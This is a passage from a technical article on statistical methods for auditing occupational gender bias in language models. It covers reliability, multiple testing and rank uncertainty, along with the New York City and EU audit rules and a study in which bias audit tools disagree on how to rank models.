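The usual confidence interval for a proportion, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples of generated text. If all 20 of a model's stories about carpenters have male main characters, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0% for the share of women, which wrongly implies that the model could never write about a female carpenter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that such intervals are usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, nominal 95%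 intervals from 100 items contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which have an upper limit of about 16% for the 20 carpenter stories.

### Measuring the reliability of occupation scores

Tests of a bias correlation compare one number per model. Whether a ranking of occupations is repeatable is a question about reliability, which the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures. Put the scores in a grid with a row for each of n occupations and a column for each of k training runs. An analysis of variance then gives three mean squares: MS(R) for differences between occupations, MS(C) for differences between runs, and MS(E) for the variation that remains. The two most useful versions of the ICC are

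ICC(3,1) = (MS(R) − MS(E)) / (MS(R) + (k − 1) × MS(E))

ICC(2,1) = (MS(R) − MS(E)) / (MS(R) + (k − 1) × MS(E) + (k/n) × (MS(C) − MS(E)))

ICC(2,1) has a term that ICC(3,1) lacks, which lowers the result when some runs lean more male overall than others. Du and colleagues used ICC(2,1) for static word embeddings trained with different seeds. It suits claims about which gender an occupation leans towards, but ICC(3,1) is better for rankings because shifting all occupations equally doesn't change their order.

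Neighbouring occupations can change order even when the ICC is high. In the invented figures for carpenter, doctor, librarian and nurse, "doctor" and "librarian" change places between the two training runs, but the log pronoun ratios still have an ICC(3,1) of 0.97. This is because the large distance between "carpenter" and "nurse" accounts for nearly all the variation. A list with many extreme jobs will therefore look more reliable than a list of similar jobs, even if every score is equally noisy.

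Averaging the scores over several runs makes them more reliable. If single runs have reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average over k runs:

R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For BERT, the correlation of 0.60 that Tang and Jiang found between seeds can serve as R. The last column of the table gives the share of misordered pairs, calculated from the reliability with the arccosine formula, which assumes normally distributed scores.

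| Runs averaged | Reliability | Pairs ordered differently from the recipe's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 8% |
| 25 | 0.97 | 5% |

Averaging five runs would halve the number of pairs of occupations ranked in the wrong order. Reaching a reliability of 0.95 would take 13 runs, and about 7% of pairs would still be in the wrong order.

Split-half reliability is a simpler check that needs no analysis of variance. A researcher randomly divides the runs into two halves, averages each occupation's scores within each half and correlates the two sets of averages. Because this correlation reflects only half the data, the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts it to the reliability of the full set. A correlation of 0.80 between halves becomes 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89. Repeating the procedure with many random splits keeps one unusual split from determining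 the result.

Researchers can split the templates in the same way, but the result then shows how much the ranking depends on the wording, not on the training run. Researchers who report reliability should therefore say what they split or repeated.

### Testing many occupations at once

Suppose a researcher tests each of 60 occupations for a gender association, using the usual 5% threshold. If no occupation had one, the tests would still flag three on average, and if the tests were independent, they would flag at least one 95% of the time. Testing every pair of occupations for a difference would produce more false alarms, because 60 occupations form 1,770 pairs, and about 88 of those would look significant by chance even if none truly differed.

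The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 60, the next smallest with 0.05 / 59, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A researcher who can accept a few mistakes in a long list may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the occupations flagged.

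Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a small number of seeds even more limiting. If the test for each occupation only counts how many runs lean male, and all n runs agree, the two-sided p-value is 2 / 2ⁿ. With five runs it is 0.06, which is not significant at the 0.05 level even without correction. Passing the Bonferroni threshold takes 12 unanimous runs for 60 occupations and 16 for Tang and Jiang's 923. Tests that use the size of the scores can reach significance with fewer runs if their assumptions hold.

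The same caution applies to the p-value of 0.009 for BERT seeds 0 and 1, which Sellam and colleagues picked from five seeds after seeing the results. Five seeds form ten pairs, and either seed in a pair could have scored higher, so a Bonferroni correction for the 20 possible one-sided tests would raise the p-value to 0.18. That correction is too strict because the tests overlap, but it shows roughly how much 0.009 could overstate the evidence.

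### Confidence sets for ranks

A ranking needs its own measure of uncertainty, because an occupation's rank depends on the scores of all the others. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, developed confidence sets for ranks, and Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, provide free software for them. Applied to occupations scored over several training runs, the method works as follows for one occupation, say "librarian":

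1. Calculate the difference between the average score of "librarian" and that of every other occupation, with a standard error for each difference.
2. Choose a margin wide enough that all these differences hold at once with 95% confidence. The software finds it by simulating the largest error among the comparisons.
3. Count the occupations that are clearly more male than "librarian" and those that are clearly less male.
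4. If a occupations are clearly more male and b are clearly less male, the rank of "librarian" lies between a + 1 and p − b, where p is the number of occupations and rank 1 is the most male.

The standard error of a difference accounts for shifts that both scores share, so differences in the runs' overall lean do not widen the confidence set. A set for one occupation's rank is called marginal. Simultaneous sets are wider but cover all the ranks at once, which makes them suitable for a published table. The software can also list every occupation that might belong in the top five or ten.

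Chetverikov and colleagues demonstrate the method on the 2018 maths scores of 37 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, but its 95% confidence set ran from 7th to 23rd. At the same confidence level, twelve countries could have been among the true top five, but only Colombia could have been last. A ranking of occupations would probably show the same pattern, with wide sets in the crowded middle and narrow ones at the ends.

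Longer lists usually make ranks less certain. Mogstad and colleagues found small confidence sets when they ranked the 50 most populous US commuting zones by how easily children rise above their parents' income. The ranking became much less informative when they included all the zones or used smaller areas. In an extreme case from the Seattle area, all but two of 397 neighbourhoods could plausibly have been in the top third, according to BFI's research brief on their work, *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods* (2022).

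Suppose a list has 60 occupations, each occupation's log pronoun ratio varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 (the illustrative value used for reversals), and the occupations vary independently. A Bonferroni margin for the 59 comparisons is 3.34 standard errors. By this rough calculation, one occupation's pronoun ratio must be about 1.3 times another's for their order to be clear with 25 runs, 1.9 times with five runs, and 4.1 times with a single run, assuming the standard deviation is known from elsewhere.

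The method was designed for samples larger than 25 runs. Its theory also assumes that researchers can estimate how all the scores vary together, which requires more runs than there are occupations. Sets based on 25 runs would therefore be approximate, but still far more informative than a numbered list alone.

### What can be done with one checkpoint

Someone with a single checkpoint can still test claims about that checkpoint. Resampling the occupations and templates shows whether a result depends on a few of them. Repeating the fine-tuning shows how much random variation that stage adds, and generating more text reduces sampling noise. None of these methods measures the effect of the pretraining seed. Earlier checkpoints from the same run are a poor substitute for other seeds, because they share the same starting weights and most of the same training.

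If other researchers have published many runs of a similar recipe, the single checkpoint can serve as a fixed baseline. Sellam and colleagues compared their own runs with the original BERT checkpoint on a reading test, and their runs scored higher by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points (95% interval). This shows only that their training procedure beats that one checkpoint. They present it as support for their procedure being better than the original one, but another run of the original procedure might have scored higher. They advise reading such comparisons conservatively.

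A researcher can also use an existing estimate of the variation between seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.11, as it was for BERT, the bias correlation from one run estimates the recipe's average on the same occupations to within about ±0.22. If the claim covers occupations in general, the margin with a sample of 60 occupations is wider, at about ±0.3. With one run each, two recipes would have to differ by about 0.30 on the same occupations for the difference to be significant.

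Qiu's results give some support for borrowing. Qiu used data from ten AI systems to predict how much the choice of software projects would affect the scores of 119 others. When the tasks came from at least two projects, the prediction was usually within 3% for the typical system, though individual systems varied much more. Qiu also used borrowed estimates to widen intervals for the maths problems, which raised coverage from 54% to at least 93% when all the problems came from ten templates. But the systems in the software comparison all faced the same programming tasks. An estimate of seed variation borrowed from BERT may be quite wrong for a model with a different design, size or training text, so a researcher should check whether the conclusion would still hold if the true value were twice as large.

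## What a bias audit can claim

Unstable scores are only a small problem for an employer that wants to know whether its hiring system treats men and women differently, because the question is about one existing system. They are a much bigger problem for a buyer that wants to know which vendor's system does this least, or for a certifier that wants to vouch for a product through future updates.

### What New York City requires

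New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Enforcement began in July 2023.

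The calculation is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

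The audit therefore measures what happens to applicants. It does not use pronoun probabilities or occupation rankings, and a low bias score on a test such as Winogender would not satisfy it.

The rule does not require confidence intervals. It allows an auditor to use test data when there are too few real applicants for a "statistically significant" audit. However, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, states that the city has set no specific requirement for statistical significance. Employers must publish the number of applicants in each group, so readers can calculate intervals themselves. The table gives intervals for the rule's own examples, calculated using a normal approximation for the logarithm of the ratio.

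| Example in the rule | Applicants | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening: women against men | 1,181 and 1,390 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 |
| "Culture fit" score: women against men | 76 and 92 | 0.82 | 0.60 to 1.12 |
| "Culture fit" score: Asian women against Hispanic men | 12 and 16 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The ratio of 0.82 is compatible with either a large disadvantage or a small advantage for women. The interval for Asian women excludes 1, but it overstates the evidence because the rule compares every group with whichever one has the highest rate. Two of the 14 groups have only four applicants. A group of four with a true rate of 50% has a 31% chance of an observed rate of 75% or more. Dividing by the highest of many such rates produces low ratios even when the tool treats everyone alike.

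The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers, even if they used the tool for different types of jobs. Pooling can hide occupational bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for nursing jobs, and the tool selects 60 women and 40 men. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and it selects 40 women and 60 men. The impact ratio is 0.67 within each occupation but 1.00 in the pooled data.

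A poor result does not oblige the employer to stop using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit therefore discloses results but does not certify the tool. Enforcement has been weak so far. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the city agency to enforce its laws more aggressively and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

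### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of these systems to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article does not prescribe a bias score, a pass mark or a confidence interval.

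These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 but left the data-governance requirements unchanged. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly provided more time and left the Act's problems in place.

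### One deployed model and its next version

An audit of a deployed model can still be informative despite seed variance. If the employer runs the same weights with the same settings as the auditor, applicants face the model that the auditor tested. The bias affects a rejected applicant in the same way whether it came from the training text or from an unlucky seed. A vendor therefore can't dismiss a bad result by pointing out that another training run might have done better.

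A good audit result applies only to the tested weights. Aribandi and colleagues advise against generalising beyond one checkpoint, and worry about practitioners who analyse one model thoroughly, retrain it and assume that the results still hold. New York's one-year limit on the age of an audit doesn't address this, because neither the law nor the rule's audit requirements mention retraining. A two-month-old audit can therefore describe weights that the vendor has already replaced.

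According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a company that substantially modifies someone else's system takes on the duties of a provider under the EU AI Act. Whether retraining counts as a substantial modification is a legal question, but retraining with a new random seed can change the audit result even if the text and code stay the same.

Many vendors also fine-tune a separate copy of their model for each client. The fine-tuning seed accounted for about three quarters of the variation in BERT's results on one pronoun test. If the seed matters as much for these copies, an auditor can learn little about the others by testing one. The vendor could instead audit a random sample of the copies and report how much the results vary.

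An auditor can usually rerun the same test items after every update, though a full audit each time may be impractical. Comparing the old and new versions item by item removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of items. Compressed versions need the same check, since quantisation can change individual answers even when the overall bias score stays the same.

### Choosing among retrained models

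Because bias differs between seeds, developers can also train several models from one recipe, measure the bias of each and release the one with the lowest score. This need not reduce accuracy, because accuracy hardly predicted bias correlations in the BERT experiments.

The results for 25 BERT seeds suggest how much a developer could gain. Their bias correlations averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that an auditor passes any model scoring below 0.30, a threshold invented for this example. The last column also assumes that half of the variation between seeds would carry over to a test with new occupations and sentences.

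| Models trained | Chance that at least one passes | Average score of the lowest | Average for that model on a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 59% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.34 |

A developer who chooses among 10 models appears to reduce the bias correlation by 0.17, but only about 0.08 of that would carry over to a new test. The rest comes from picking a model that happens to do well on the items used for the choice. If none of the reduction carried over, the developer could pass the audit without reducing bias.

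Training several models and choosing the one with the lowest bias score can reduce a real disparity or just help a model pass the audit. The auditor can distinguish these outcomes by testing the chosen model on a different set of occupations and sentences, which the developer has not seen. The audit report should also state how many models the developer trained and how the developer chose among them, because the lowest of 25 scores needs a different interpretation from the score of a single model.

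Even a real improvement applies only to the chosen model file, because the training recipe hasn't changed. If the developer retrains once with the same recipe, the new model's expected score is 0.45 again. It would score above 0.28, the average for the lowest of 10, about 94% of the time. The developer would have to repeat the selection at every retraining. Selecting on bias correlation alone could also leave a general lean towards men unchanged.

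### Averaging repeated answers

An audit that runs each prompt only once on a generative model may give an unrepresentative result, so Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*, ran their test 50 times per model and averaged the scores. FilBBQ has 10,576 prompts in Filipino, built from 123 templates about gender and sexual orientation. In the ambiguous prompts, the text does not include enough information to tell which of two people fits a description, so the correct answer is "unknown".

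Each template receives a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer and −1 means that it always gives the opposite one. On the stereotype that women are emotional, scores from single runs ranged from −1 to 1, so a single run could have shown either a strong stereotype or its reverse. The 50-run averages were 0.57 for one generative model and 0.22 for another.

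Some of this spread may come from small samples, since a template has between 8 and 200 prompts. Averaging over runs reduces the spread whatever its cause. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.5, one run would estimate the model's average score to within about ±1, and 50 runs to within ±0.14. An auditor who reported only the lowest of ten runs would understate the average by about 0.8, even though the model had not changed. Auditors should therefore fix the number of runs in advance.

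The 50 seeds in FilBBQ are sampling seeds, so the averages apply only to the tested checkpoint. Gamboa and colleagues also list average scores without the intervals that would show how precise those averages are. For example, one model averaged 0.78 on the stereotype that women are nurses and men are doctors, in prompts where the text gives the answer.

### Ten audit tools on ten models

A comparison of vendors can also depend on which test the buyer uses. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, tested this by running ten audit tools on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each tool had 12 to 40 items, for a total of 268 items about 40 occupations. The researchers gave each item to each model three times at temperature zero, making 8,040 calls in total.

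Two tools, BBQ and BiasAsker, found almost no bias because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. The table shows the other eight. A positive direction means the models favoured men or followed a stereotype, and a negative one means they favoured women. Reliability is the split-half reliability across a tool's items.

| Tool | What the model does | Average direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
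| Marked Personas | Writes a description of a person | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers an opinion survey about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.00 | negative |
| BOLD | Continues a text | −0.04 | negative |
| Reference Letters | Writes a reference | −0.04 | negative |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
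| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that all eight tools detect occupational gender bias, because their confidence intervals exclude zero. This conclusion is too generous because they averaged the absolute values of the models' scores, so random errors alone would produce an interval above zero. Discrim-Eval counts as a detection at 0.04, although its signed average is 0.00 and its sign was no more stable than chance when the researchers resampled the items. The evidence is much better for the five tools with a clear direction: Marked Personas, WinoBias, OpinionQA, Hiring and BiasLab.

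The tools did not agree on which models were most biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all tools rank the models identically. W was 0.07 for the eight tools (p = 0.83), while chance alone gives about 0.12 on average and a significant result required more than 0.23. The comparison covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer the Hiring questions.

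The disagreement matters to a buyer, as scores for four of the models show.

| Model | WinoBias | Marked Personas | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.11 | 0.16 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.18 | 0.56 | −0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Mistral Large was the most biased of the ten models on WinoBias and Marked Personas but had no net bias on Hiring. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score on Marked Personas but strongly favoured women on Hiring. A vendor could therefore pick whichever test made its model look best.

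### Why the tools disagree

The tools may disagree because they measure different things, or because they measure the same thing with too much noise. To find out which, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, which should be easier to tell apart. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between tools remained no better than chance. With six tools, W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone. Only two of the six tools rated the weaker group as more biased.

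Guey and colleagues take this as evidence, though not proof, that the tools measure different things. But the tools may still have been too noisy to agree. If two tools measure the same quantity with reliabilities R₁ and R₂, their scores should correlate at only about √(R₁R₂). For BiasLab and OpinionQA with all 16 models, that is √(0.22 × 0.13), or 0.17. Averaging over all pairs of tools, and treating the three tools without a reported improvement as pure noise, gives an expected W of about 0.21, compared with 0.17 by chance. So the control could hardly have detected agreement even if the tools measured the same thing. The control also left out WinoBias and Hiring, the two most reliable tools.

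The opposite directions of bias are better evidence of a real difference between tasks, because noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. Models tended to follow stereotypes when they wrote freely or resolved pronouns, but tended to favour women when they had to choose a candidate. The same split appeared for social class, where models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 forced hiring decisions but wrote mildly stereotyped descriptions.

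A model can follow gender stereotypes and also favour women. For example, it can describe nurses as women and carpenters as men, yet prefer a woman when two candidates are equally qualified. The first behaviour concerns the order of occupations, and the second concerns the model's overall lean. Chen and colleagues found both in their story-writing test. Putting both behaviours on one scale makes the tools seem to contradict each other more than they do.

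### How many items a ranking needs

Guey and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how many items each tool would need to rank the ten models with a reliability of 0.8. Marked Personas would need about 248 instead of 40, BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32, and Hiring about 38 instead of 12. These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the reliability of Hiring runs from −0.54 to 0.97, so 12 items might already be enough, or adding items might never raise the reliability to 0.8.

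The small item banks also limit what the study shows about the original tools. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten tools and did not check their versions against published results. Their WinoBias had at most 40 items, while the original has 3,160 sentences. By the same formula, about 120 items would raise the rebuilt version's reliability from 0.57 to 0.8, so the full WinoBias might well rank these models reliably, though only on how they resolve pronouns.

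With eight tools and nine models, the study can rule out strong agreement between these short tests but not weak agreement. For other forms of bias, the tools appeared to agree on age (W = 0.32, p = 0.012) but not on social class (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). The age result used only seven models, and it lost significance when the researchers dropped two tools that barely distinguished between those models.

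The study varied the audit tool but not the training seed. It tested only one released version of each model, so it cannot show whether a retrained version would keep its rank on the same tool.

A buyer doesn't need all ten tools to agree, though. If the system will screen applicants for nursing and engineering jobs, the buyer can test each vendor's system on that task with realistic applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. Using the same applications for every system allows a paired comparison with a confidence interval. The result can support a choice between two specific versions for that task, but not a claim that one vendor's models are less biased in general.

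### What an audit should report

Readers can judge how far an audit applies only if they know what the auditor tested and how. A report should include:

- The exact version of the model, including any fine-tuning or compression, and the date of the test. A product name is not enough, because a vendor can update the model behind it.
- The number of training runs and how the developer chose among them. If there was only one, the report should say so. Seeds or repeated runs used to generate answers belong in a separate entry.
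- Every template or prompt, the settings and the scoring rule, with results for each wording as well as the average.
- A score and confidence interval for each occupation. The report should explain what the interval covers, for example the choice of sentences but not the training seed. If it ranks the occupations, it should give a range of plausible ranks for each.
- The rates of refusals and neutral answers, separately from the bias score. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals on the Hiring test are neither a score of zero nor missing data. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models with a neutral option chose a person less often, but that their remaining choices were still heavily skewed. The report should therefore also give the direction of the answers that did favour someone.
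- The scope of the claim, meaning the task, language, occupations and model version it covers, and which changes to the system require a new test.

Suppose an audit report states: "Vendor A's model is less gender-biased than Vendor B's." With invented figures, a properly limited version might read:

> "On December 1, 2026, version 4.1 of Vendor A's model and version 7.0 of Vendor B's were each asked to assess the same 1,200 pairs of job applications in 60 occupations. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's gender. Vendor A's model gave different recommendations for 6% of pairs, and Vendor B's for 8%. These percentages exclude pairs the models refused to assess, which were 3% for Vendor A's and 1% for Vendor B's. The difference was 2 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 5, resampling occupations), so the test does not establish which version is less biased on this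 task. Scores for each occupation are in the appendix. The results do not cover other tasks or retrained versions of either model."
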